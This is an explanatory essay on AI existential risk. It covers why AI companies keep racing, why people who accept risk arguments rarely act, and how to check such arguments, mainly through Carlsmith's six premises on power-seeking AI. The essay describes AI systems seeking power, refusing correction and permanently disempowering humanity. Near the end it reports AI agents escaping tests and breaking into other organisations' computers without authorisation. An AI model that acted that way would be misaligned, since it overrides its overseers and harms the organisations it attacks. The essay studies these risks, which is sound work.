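Anthropic in particular has long answered the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not any single company builds it, and that a company leaving the race would give its place to less careful rivals. A company that stays among the leaders, the argument goes, can study the most capable models, develop safety methods that others copy, and have a say when governments write the rules. On this view, someone who takes the danger seriously may have a duty to build powerful AI and do it well.

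The argument for building AI in order to reduce its risk holds up if its premises are true. Suppose a company's leaders think the chance of AI ending humanity is 20% if they quit and 17% if they stay. They should then stay, even though they are helping to build something they think is this dangerous. An observer who calls them insincere for accepting a 17% risk overlooks the 20% risk they expect if they quit.

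Critics reply that the company also speeds up everyone else. If its safety work lowers the risk by 3 points but the extra competition raises it by 4, the company is making the world more dangerous while sincerely believing the opposite. Nobody can observe either number. Every company can also justify taking part by pointing to its rivals, which could keep them all racing even if they would all prefer to stop. Coxon similarly described Anthropic as a place where people understand the stakes well but "are locked in a race to get there first".

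The critics seem right that the argument can't justify staying however much harm the company does. The argument's supporters should be able to say how much extra speed would be too much and what would make them leave. But the critics rarely show that the company does more harm than good, which would require knowing what its rivals would have done without it.

Continuing to build AI is weak evidence of a company's sincerity about risk, since a company that cared only about profit would do the same. Choices that the two kinds of company would make differently are better evidence. A company that builds AI only because others would do it worse should want rules that bind everyone, including itself. It should also welcome inspectors it can't dismiss and publish results that make its own products look bad. A company that mainly wants to win has much less reason to do any of this, though it may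 support rules that hurt its rivals more than itself.

By this standard, Anthropic's change of policy in February is hard to interpret. Its defenders are right that it follows from the case for staying at the frontier, because a company without a clear lead achieves little by pausing alone. Its critics are also right that a promise to pause only when comfortably ahead applies only when pausing would do the company little harm. The old pledge would have been useful to outsiders because keeping it might have hurt Anthropic, and they would have seen whether the company kept it.

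## Why do people accept the argument and not act on it?

People who accept the argument for AI risk but don't act on it may not really expect what they say they expect. They may expect it without feeling it, intend to act but never get round to it, or be frightened and see no way to avoid the danger. They may also have concluded, perhaps correctly, that nothing they could do is worth doing. All of these people behave alike, and hardly any experiments on AI risk distinguish between them, so most of the evidence comes from philosophy and from research on health and safety warnings.

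### Repeating a conclusion

*Notional and Real Assent*, a chapter of the English theologian John Henry Newman's *Grammar of Assent* (1870), describes two ways of agreeing to a sentence. A person gives notional assent when she thinks of the sentence's subject in the abstract, and real assent when she thinks of it as something concrete that she could see or remember. The philosopher H. H. Price gives an example in *Newman's Distinction between Real and Notional Assent*, one of his Gifford Lectures. Everyone agrees that the United States is very large, but someone who spends three and a half days crossing it by train comes to agree in a new way, even though she could have looked up the distance before she left.

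Newman thought that concrete things move people in a way that abstractions can't. He also noticed that reasoning works best on abstractions, so a conclusion that someone reaches through a very clear argument may do little to move her. The argument for AI risk is a chain of reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet, so on Newman's account we should expect many people to find it convincing and remain unmoved.

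Price stresses that notional assent can be entirely sincere. The more suspicious cases belong to a weak form of it that Newman called profession and described as "little more than assertions". His examples include a man who calls himself a Liberal because he was brought up as one, and the public repeating a famous scientist's argument as if they had understood it. Someone can know the arguments and still only profess the conclusion, just as a schoolboy can learn a geometry proof by heart. So in Newman's terms, someone who says "I can't follow this, but I trust the researchers who are worried" is better off than someone who recites all four premises without understanding them, because the person who trusts the researchers does assent to their authority.

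Newman's scheme fits AI risk imperfectly. He held that assent is all or nothing, which leaves no room for a p(doom) of 10%. He also relied heavily on mental images, and his own were unusually vivid. He could call up the flavour of a peach or the scent of a clematis at will. Price points out that when the scientist Francis Galton later asked people to picture their breakfast table, some apparently had no visual images at all. Presumably those people still avoided danger, so a vivid picture isn't necessary to act on a belief.

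Another possibility is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "belief in belief". A person can think it is good to believe something, and so say she believes it, without expecting it to be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story adapted from the astronomer Carl Sagan. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. When his neighbour asks to see it, he says it is invisible. When she offers to listen for its breathing, he says it is silent, and when she offers to throw flour into the air to reveal its outline, he says flour would pass through it. He knows which excuse he will need before anyone runs the test, so some part of him must expect the garage to be empty.

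In a circle where taking AI risk seriously marks a person as thoughtful, someone might say there is a 30% chance of catastrophe for much the same reason that people praise a fashionable novel. If so, we would expect her estimate to change when her friends change, and her to have few opinions about what will happen on the way to a catastrophe. Her belief also shouldn't affect even choices that require no sacrifice from her, which makes her advice to other people a good test. For example, it shouldn't change what she tells a nephew who is about to start ten years of medical training.

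Having an excuse ready doesn't prove that a belief is empty, though. Someone may honestly think that a dangerous AI system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, and so expect calm years before then. But she still has to be even-handed about evidence. In his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone say roughly that they would accept experimental evidence as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. If an alarming test result would raise her p(doom), a test that might have produced one but didn't should lower it.

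Nobody has measured how common shallow belief in AI risk is. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but they vote based on other issues. We would expect this if shallow belief were very common, but we would also expect it under nearly every other explanation.

### Believing without feeling

A glass walkway that opened at the Grand Canyon in 2007 reaches 70 feet out from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. A newspaper reporter saw one visitor clutching the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, not daring to move to the middle. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that the visitors who walk out believe the glass will hold, since otherwise they wouldn't step onto it. But they also have an automatic response, which she puts into words as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!" and calls an alief. An alief combines an impression, a feeling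 and an impulse to act, and people's surroundings can set it off whatever they believe.

Gendler rules out several more familiar explanations. The visitors don't secretly doubt the glass, because they don't come back feeling that they had a lucky escape. They aren't deceiving themselves, because they readily say that the walkway is safe. They haven't forgotten that it is safe either. People can act against a fact even while stating it, as Gendler did when she travelled to a meeting without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. She searched her bag for the wallet to put the money away while explaining to him that she didn't have it.

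The visitor on the glass walkway believes she is safe but feels in danger. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% believes she is in danger but doesn't feel it, because she wakes up in the same bedroom and catches the same bus as last year. Gendler thinks such responses influence behaviour a great deal. For example, a person who sets her watch five minutes fast still hurries when she looks at it, although she knows the real time.

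But alief explains less of the inaction than it may seem to. Gendler's signs of what a person with mixed behaviour really believes include what she says when asked, how she would bet, what she infers from the belief, and her overall conduct. Visitors who walk out on the glass show all of these signs of believing it is safe. Someone who has accepted the argument for AI risk for ten years without letting it affect one considered decision lacks the last sign. A calm alief may explain why she isn't anxious in daily life, but not why she never considers AI when choosing a charity or a career, because a belief should be able to influence such slow, deliberate choices.

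Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, would describe her differently. One of his cases is a person who sincerely says that the races are equal in intelligence but often acts as if they weren't. He thinks that such a person's judgment when she speaks doesn't match her settled tendencies, and that it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say she believes what she says. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims, and other philosophers see no need for a separate mental state. Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "belief". For someone who never acts, though, Schwitzgebel's description seems better, because it allows that she may only partly believe what she says.

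If people fail to act because the argument doesn't move them emotionally, a vivid demonstration should lead them to act even when it tells them nothing new. For example, someone who already expected AI agents to break out of a test might have started donating after the Hugging Face attack even though her p(doom) stayed the same. This is hard to check because most people both react emotionally to a real incident and learn something from it.

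### Alarm that comes late

Carlsmith has described this gap in himself. When he first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. After more reading he took the argument seriously, and he later worked on the subject professionally, but it still felt abstract. He once asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford how he should imagine AI killing people, and the person answered "whirling knives". He became much more worried after trying the new language models of early 2023, even though he had expected models to improve quickly.

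Carlsmith thinks he had probably broken the rule that came up with the cruxes in the eight-week debate: a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The rule also applies to someone who is waiting to be frightened. Suppose a woman says that her p(doom) is 5%. She thinks it equally likely that in five years AI will be so capable that she will put the risk at 40%, or that progress will have stalled and she will put it at 4%. Her estimate now should be:

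(0.5 × 40%) + (0.5 × 4%) = 22%.

She has left out evidence that she already half expects to see. This could affect whether she acts, because she may think 5% is too low to do anything about but 22% is high enough. By the time she reaches 40%, there may be less that anyone can do.

Carlsmith uses a bet to show how the inconsistency can cost money. A hypothetical ticket pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe. A man expects that his p(doom) would be 20% if a frighteningly clever new model appeared, so he agrees to sell the ticket for $30 if that happens. When it does, he is more scared than he expected, and his p(doom) is 50%. He must now sell the ticket for $30, although he values it at $50.

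Carlsmith found the same error in his own work. In a 2021 report he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply that if such systems existed, he would put the risk at only about 8% (5/65). On reflection he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

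The rule still allows someone to expect to become more worried. In an example Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. A mile before the waterfall, she will pass either a sign saying that there isn't one or no sign at all. She should expect, with 80% confidence, that her estimate will soon rise to 10%, because the 20% chance that it will fall to zero balances the rise. But she can't consistently expect it to jump to 50% when she sees no sign. Likewise, someone who thinks that very capable AI is likely but probably harmless can expect to worry somewhat more as it approaches.

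All this assumes her later fear would be worth listening to. Carlsmith once treated his own lack of fear as an important warning, and he still thinks that someone who claims a belief but doesn't feel or act on it should stop and wonder why. People can have a gut feeling that something is wrong with an argument before they can say what it is. Those who urge others to ignore their instincts are sometimes trying to get past a useful defence.

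He now trusts his gut less on AI because he has seen it fail in similar cases. Young men who know that war is terrible have still been shocked by the trenches. Most people don't feel that they are going to die, which is no evidence that they won't. His gut also reacted to things he had already predicted. In April 2023 he read about an experiment in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, and he suddenly felt more inclined to think he might be living in a simulation, though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he had agreed.

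Feelings can also make people overestimate a risk. Someone with a phobia of flying will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, and she shouldn't raise her estimate beforehand to match. Carlsmith calls it a judgement call whether to defer to a future reaction, but he leans towards trusting his future self, who will know more. He adds that this should also apply if his future self is calmer.

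The arithmetic is sound, but the woman in the first example can't use it to tell whether 40% would be insight or panic. If she thinks it would be panic, she can stay at 5%. But she should then be able to say now what she would have to see to justify that much alarm. Otherwise, she can easily dismiss whatever happens.

People who feel the danger more strongly don't always do more about it. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith's essay, a student who helped run a university effective altruism group describes how, over about six months, he came to feel that he would die one day and that AI might kill everyone. He became depressed, put off his exams and ran the group badly. He also cared less about helping others and more about saving himself. He examined his beliefs about AI more closely and thinks they improved somewhat, but he doesn't think this made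 up for the harm.

This is one person's experience, and he gives reasons why others may fare better. He had a history of obsessive rumination and other troubles at the time. He had also always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. That ability counts against the idea that people must feel a danger before they can act on it. Carlsmith, whose essay included a short warning about mental health, replied that how to live with such feelings is a separate question from whether they are accurate.

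### Meaning to act

Some people believe the argument, feel its force and decide to do something, but then don't do it. Psychologists call this the intention-behaviour gap. Intentions do predict behaviour. Prestwich et al. (2015) cite a review of 422 studies with 82,107 participants, in which intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour. But this doesn't show that intentions caused the behaviour. For example, people who already exercise tend to intend to exercise, so habit could produce much of the link.

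Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experimental tests of whether stronger intentions change behaviour. In each, researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, then compared their behaviour with a control group's. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour.

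So the effect on behaviour was a bit more than half as large as the effect on intentions. These figures compare group averages, so they don't show what share of people kept their resolutions. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a later review by the same two psychologists, adds that statistical simulations also suggest that changing people's intentions doesn't guarantee a change in their behaviour.

The loss between intention and action is probably greater for AI risk, though nobody has measured it. Someone who resolves to exercise more knows what that involves and can start this evening, while someone who resolves to "do something about AI" first has to work out what to do and has no deadline. The effect can also shrink earlier, because a person can become more worried without forming any intention to act. In Gates's interviews, far more researchers reported a lasting effect on their beliefs than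 a new action at work.

People who fail in this way probably regret it and respond well to practical help. A woman who has meant for a year to write to her representative may do it at once if a friend sits down with her with the address and a draft. Someone who only professed to be worried would be more likely to make an excuse.

### Fear with nothing to do

Warnings about AI often describe an enormous danger and give the reader nothing to do about it. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, an influential 1992 theory of how people respond to frightening messages, predicts that such warnings are unlikely to lead to action. In the model, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them, and they ignore it if it seems minor. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider their efficacy, meaning whether a response would work and whether they could carry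 it out. They try to control the danger if they think they have an effective response. Otherwise they try to control their fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

On this theory, a person could stop reading about AI because she found the argument convincing, and she might then look much like someone who had never believed it.

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested this and other theories by combining data from 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message about a danger with people who received a less frightening one or none. The researchers measured the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour in standard deviations, and usually averaged the results when a study measured more than one of these.

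| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 |
| Messages with a statement about efficacy | 0.43 |
| Messages without one | 0.21 |
| Messages that recommend doing something once | 0.43 |
| Messages that recommend doing something repeatedly | 0.21 |
| Very frightening messages compared with moderately frightening ones | −0.05 |

Messages that told people what would work, or that they could do it, had about twice the effect of those that didn't. But messages without such a statement still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired. So their results support a mild version of the theory, that efficacy statements help, and contradict the stronger claim that fear without them makes things worse.

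In the same analysis, making a moderately frightening message more frightening had no detectable effect, although this comparison rests on only 21 samples. Messages that stressed how terrible a danger was, without stressing that it threatened the reader personally, improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that stressed both also changed behaviour. Campaigners who want people to act may therefore gain little from describing extinction in more gruesome detail, and more from explaining why it could happen to their audience and asking for a single, one-time action.

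The evidence on efficacy isn't settled. The studies that included efficacy statements may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. A much smaller meta-analysis covered six experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. In those, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, which is closer to Witte's theory.

We can't learn much from either analysis about a danger with no known remedy. Many of the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined dealt with dangers such as smoking, tetanus and drunk driving. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus knows that a vaccine exists even if the leaflet doesn't mention it, but someone who reads that AI may kill everyone often knows of no remedy. Her sense of efficacy could be lower than that of almost anyone in these studies, so avoidance might be more common with AI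 than their averages suggest. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same warning about AI, adding a believable account of what people can do for only one group, and then offering everyone more to read. If Witte is right, the group without the account should turn down the offer more often, even if both groups report the same p(doom).

### One in a hundred million

Accepting the argument and not acting on it can also be a reasonable choice. Suppose a woman could lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a hundred million if she spent a year working to make AI safer.

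The year is worth almost nothing to her own survival. A one in a hundred million chance of death is about the risk of driving a few miles, by the usual estimates of road safety. If she valued her own life at $10 million, she should be willing to pay ten cents to avoid it. The year changes her chances by the same tiny amount however high her p(doom) is, even if she is sure that AI will otherwise kill her.

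For humanity as a whole, the calculation looks quite different:

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 80.

Her year of work saves 80 lives in expectation. That figure is an average, because she will very probably save nobody, but there is a tiny chance that her work will save everyone. Even so, few people could do that much good in a year any other way.

Reducing AI risk is what economists call a collective-action problem. Everybody would be safer if many people worked on it, but each person would put in all the effort for her own share and get almost none of the benefit. If all eight billion people cared only about themselves, they could all agree that the danger was grave and still do nothing, without anyone being confused or insincere. A person who says "I think this might kill me, and I'm not doing anything about it" may simply have weighed her own effort against her own benefit.

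She may still be open to criticism for not caring about the other 80 lives. But most people could save lives by giving to well-run health charities and don't, and we don't conclude that they doubt malaria kills people. Her inaction would be stronger evidence about her beliefs if she were otherwise generous. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to distant strangers, has a p(doom) of 20% and has never considered giving anything to reduce it should be able to explain to herself why.

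### Doubt about what helps

Someone who accepts the argument may not act on it because she doesn't know which actions help. Neel Nanda stays at an AI company to reduce the danger from AI, while Jeffrey Ladish left one because of that danger, and an outsider can't easily tell which of them is doing more good. Safety research might make AI systems easier to control, or it might make them more useful and so speed up the AI race. A campaign for regulation might lead to good laws, or to bad ones that discredit the cause.

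If her year's work might raise the risk by as much as it might lower it, the 80 lives shrink quickly:

| Chance that her work helps | Chance that it does equal harm | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80 |
| 60% | 40% | 16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | −16 |

Suppose the year would cost her $80,000 in lost earnings, and she could instead keep her job and give that sum to a health charity, which would save 16 people at $5,000 per life. At 60% confidence she should be indifferent between the two, and below that she should choose the charity, even if her p(doom) is very high. This comparison leaves out future generations and assumes she counts only lives. A modest doubt about the direction of an effect can therefore matter more than a large disagreement about the size of the risk.

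Doubt of this kind is a reason to find out more before acting. A month of reading and talking to people might be the most useful month of her year if it could move her from 60% to either 90% or 30%. Some options also carry less risk of harm than others, so her doubt is unlikely to apply equally to joining an AI company and to paying for independent tests of its models.

### Small chances of enormous stakes

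Another reason people don't act is that they refuse to let tiny probabilities of vast stakes decide how they live. Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging, and Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a magical reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward. Suppose he promises to save a thousand trillion lives in another world, and Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance he is telling the truth. The expected value of the offer is then 1,000 lives saved, so if Pascal always follows expected value, he must hand over the wallet.

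Almost everyone thinks he should keep it. Some critics say the argument for AI risk works the same way, by making the stakes so large that the probability hardly matters.

This is a weak criticism of taking AI risk seriously, because the probabilities researchers give aren't tiny. Societies spend a great deal to avoid dangers far less likely than 5% or 10%, and people wear seat belts on journeys where their chance of dying is much less than one in a million. Someone who thinks the probability is one in a trillion can make the criticism, but she disagrees with the argument, so her inaction needs no further explanation.

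The objection is more interesting when it concerns the difference one person makes, because one in a hundred million is a tiny chance. Whether that chance resembles the mugger's offer depends on where the number comes from. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety for ten years and together lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Each of their 100,000 years of work then accounts for one part in a hundred million. The woman's number is her share of a substantial reduction, much as one vote is a share of an election result. If all 10,000 people refused to do the work because their own shares were too small, they would together give up 8 million expected lives. So ignoring every probability below one in a million can't be the right rule for a group whose members all follow it.

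But nobody has measured what a year of safety work achieves. If she chose "one in a hundred million" only because it sounds modest, the real figure might be a thousand times smaller, or negative, and her 80 lives are mostly a guess multiplied by eight billion. The problem gets worse if she counts everyone who might ever live. With a thousand trillion future people, even a one in a hundred trillion chance of preventing extinction would be worth ten lives, and people could claim a chance like that for almost any activity loosely connected with AI. She is then in much the same position as Pascal and can reasonably decline.

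So she can act on a small probability when she can trace it to a plausible joint effort, and distrust it when it matters only because the stakes are so large. There is no agreed rule for the cases in between, and careful people will disagree about when to act.

### When inaction counts against someone

Doing nothing is poor evidence that a person is insincere about her p(doom). Someone who puts it at 10% but has no relevant skills, doubts that campaigns work and gives little to any cause would probably do nothing even if she were sincere. Her lack of dread isn't good evidence either, since people are often calm about dangers they fully believe in, including their own deaths.

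There is more reason to doubt her sincerity if the belief should change a choice that is easy, up to her and good for her, but doesn't. If she says everyone will almost certainly be dead in ten years, but keeps saving the trip she has always dreamed of for her retirement, she probably doesn't believe what she says. Even then, she may not be lying. Newman thought people who merely profess a belief often don't realize that they don't hold it.

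Someone can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still be irrational, by her own standards, in not acting on that belief. One woman decided a year ago to write to her representative, still thinks she should, and hasn't done it. Another avoids the subject because it frightens her, although she knows of something useful she could do. A third expects to be alarmed later and thinks the alarm would be justified, but gives it no weight today.

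It isn't irrational in this sense to care mainly about oneself, or to refuse to act on tiny probabilities, as long as a person refuses consistently. Honest doubt about what helps is also a good excuse, but it should make her curious. If she says she would act if she knew how, but has never spent an afternoon trying to find out, she is using doubt to explain away her inaction, just as the dragon's owner uses its invisibility to explain why nobody can see it.

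Researchers could partly separate these groups with an experiment. They could recruit people who give a p(doom) of at least 10% but have never done anything about it, and randomly assign them to receive a prepared letter and a fixed time to send it, good evidence that such letters influence politicians, a vivid demonstration with no new information, or nothing. If people given the prepared letter sent more letters than those given nothing, that would suggest that they had intended to act but hadn't followed through. An increase among people given the evidence would suggest that they had seen no point in acting, and an increase among those shown the demonstration would suggest that they hadn't felt the danger. People who didn't respond to any of these might not really hold the belief, or might have good reasons to do nothing. To find out which, the researchers would have to ask them which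 choices their belief had ever changed.

The excuse that one person makes no difference also gets weaker as a person's influence grows. A minister or the head of an AI company might be able to change the risk by one part in 100,000, which is a thousand times more than the woman with a year to spare could. That would be worth 80,000 lives in expectation. Inaction by a minister who accepts the argument is therefore much harder to explain than inaction by a voter, which is little evidence of what she believes.

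## How can someone check an argument about AI risk, and their own reaction to it?

A person can check an argument about AI risk by listing its premises, giving each one a probability, and seeing which ones she doubts. She can do the same with arguments that the risk is small. Her own reaction is harder to check. A few procedures have reduced bias or disagreement on other subjects, but researchers have hardly tested them on AI risk.

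### Six premises and their product

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the case for AI risk into six premises. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith later decided that the report's 5% estimate was too low.

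The last two columns give the total if one premise moves by ten points and the others stay the same.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Total if ten points lower | Total if ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
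| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Carlsmith multiplies his six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

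Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that multiplying conditional probabilities doesn't require the steps to be independent. But the reader has to estimate each probability as if she had already seen the earlier premises come true. If she doubts that AI will ever be very capable, she should give the first premise a lower probability. If she also lowers the fifth because "AI won't be clever enough to take over", she is counting much of the same doubt twice. When she estimates the fifth, she should imagine systems that have already outperformed the best humans at important tasks and done a trillion dollars of damage.

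A change of ten points matters most for the third and fifth premises, because ten points is a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of 80%. Carlsmith gives reasons on both sides for each. On the third, he expects that building a system that would never seek power in any situation would be very hard, since developers select systems for how they behave and don't directly control their objectives. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many that don't. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than humanity permanently losing control. But he also thinks a world with that much damage from AI would already be in serious trouble.

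Changing the probability of one premise by ten percentage points has little effect on the total, but changing several together has a large effect. If every premise rises by ten points, except the sixth, which rises to 100%, the total is 12.7%. If every premise falls by ten points, the total is 1.6%. So two readers could differ by at most 20 points on each premise and reach totals that differ by a factor of nearly eight.

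In a note from May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Modest changes to all of them could account for the increase. In the original report, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high estimates for the premises.

### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people often misuse this method, and calls the mistake the multiple stage fallacy. The blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes his explanation in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). One of Yudkowsky's examples is the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote about six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail. A candidate with an even chance of passing each stage would have less than a 2% chance of passing all six, but Trump won the nomination.

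Yudkowsky describes three errors. When people estimate the later stages of an argument, they don't adjust enough for the assumption that the earlier ones happened. Someone who has watched Trump win the first four stages has learned that her picture of the election was wrong, and it is hard to learn as much by only imagining it. People also forget that there may be other routes to the same result. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic who wants a low number can get one by adding stages. A reader who never goes above 80% for any stage can't get a total above about 51% with three stages, 26% with six or 11% with ten.

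Kaufman had used the method to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky had called the result a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional and that he could see only one realistic route to revival. He adds that people often use the method to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the total.

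But a business can count customers at every step, and nobody has counted anything comparable for AI catastrophes. Kaufman also concedes that people struggle to take in a surprise they are only imagining. An early version of his own estimate had so many leftover categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons", which is close to the third error Yudkowsky describes.

Carlsmith knew about these problems and tried to test for them by rewriting his argument with only three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admits this is only mildly reassuring, because he was used to the six premises by then and was trying to keep his answers consistent. He also warns against the opposite mistake of merging premises until nobody notices how many things have to happen.

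A reader who is new to the argument can do a better test than Carlsmith could. She can write down her overall probability of catastrophe before she looks at the premises, then work through them and compare. If she first wrote 20% and the premises give 5%, her two estimates conflict. She may have set some premises too low, the list may leave out a route to catastrophe that she had in mind, or the 20% may have been only a feeling.

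Carlsmith's list leaves out some routes. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises, for instance if someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when there is no strong incentive to. His total excludes catastrophes in which AI helps the wrong people gain power. It also excludes what *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economies and political systems until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

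Probabilities multiply along a route, but separate routes add. Suppose a woman gives Carlsmith's route 5%, and thinks that if it doesn't happen there is a 3% chance of a slow collapse. Her p(doom) from the two together is:

5% + (0.95 × 3%) = 7.9%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts two routes into one formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI transforms the economy, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals are misaligned, and p₄ that it won't accept correction even though its goals seemed acceptable. With invented values of 80%, 50%, 30% and 20%, the first route has a probability of 12% and the second 5.6%. Someone who counted only the first route would miss almost a third of the total risk.

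### When many things must go right

Splitting an argument into steps can also raise p(doom). Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks many separate things have to go right for humanity to survive. For example, someone has to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisations involved have to manage the technology safely, and there has to be a way to use it that stops anyone else from causing a disaster. If survival needed three independent things to go right, each with a 45% chance, the chance of survival would be about 9%.

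An outcome is conjunctive if it needs several things to happen and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough. Carlsmith's premises make catastrophe conjunctive, while Soares treats it as disjunctive because any one failure can cause it.

Yudkowsky's objections also apply to Soares's framing. People who avoid extreme probabilities will rarely give a safety requirement a 99% chance, so a longer list will make survival look less likely. They may also ignore how much the requirements depend on each other. In the earlier example, survival has five requirements, each with an 80% chance, which gives 33% if they are independent. Suppose instead that governments and companies have a 50% chance of being competent, and that each requirement has a 98% chance if they are and a 62% chance if they aren't. Each requirement still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is now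 about 50%.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then classify the ways humanity might survive. They suggest starting from destruction and looking for what could prevent it. Most writers instead assume survival and look for threats to it, according to *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on their paper.

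This makes survival disjunctive, because humanity needs only one of the stories to come true. If there are four, and each has a 50% chance of coming true if the earlier ones fail, the chance of destruction is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. A reader therefore still has to judge how likely each story is. The framing may influence that judgment, because people who look for examples of something tend to find them, so a reader who has spent an hour listing ways humanity could be destroyed should probably spend as long listing ways it could survive.

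A person's probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%, so she can check her estimates by seeing whether both framings give the same answer. If she gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's premises and a 33% chance of survival from a list of safety requirements, her estimates don't account for the other 62%. Routes to catastrophe that Carlsmith leaves out might explain some of that, but probably not most of it. More likely, she has treated something as a requirement that isn't one, or has set some of her probabilities too low.

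To find the mistake, she can ask of each item on a list whether changing that item alone would change the outcome. Only items that would change it belong in a product of probabilities. For example, "every company solves alignment" is not a requirement for survival if people could contain a badly aligned system from one company.

The more natural framing depends mainly on whether people can recover from a failure. If one escaped system could end human control for good, everyone who runs such a system has to avoid that failure every time. If 20 companies each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all of them do is 36%. If people can contain a failure and learn from it, a catastrophe requires a series of failures, each happening despite the response to the one before.

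Carlsmith's premises contain some of each. The fourth requires only that some systems cause serious damage, so it becomes more likely as more companies use such systems. The fifth requires that people fail to contain the damage. Carlsmith thinks people might well contain even AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, and that such incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He worries that AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from the early failures. Even if it improves slowly, people might not find a safe method that is also competitive, and careful companies would then keep losing ground to reckless ones.

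### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 bears on

Evidence about AI rarely affects all six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the premises to narrower claims that researchers can investigate, such as whether AI systems will detect if they are in training or in use.

The first two premises look stronger than they did in 2021. AI reached a gold-medal standard in mathematics sooner than most forecasters expected, AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, and companies are competing hard to build more capable ones. Estimates of 65% and 80% for these premises are probably now too low.

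The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 also give some support to the third premise. Neither company had authorised them, and both had tried to train their models to behave well. But an agent that attacks the wrong target during a hacking test may be carrying out its task too eagerly rather than seeking power for a goal of its own. Anthropic's tests were also badly configured, which makes those break-ins weaker evidence about the models' goals.

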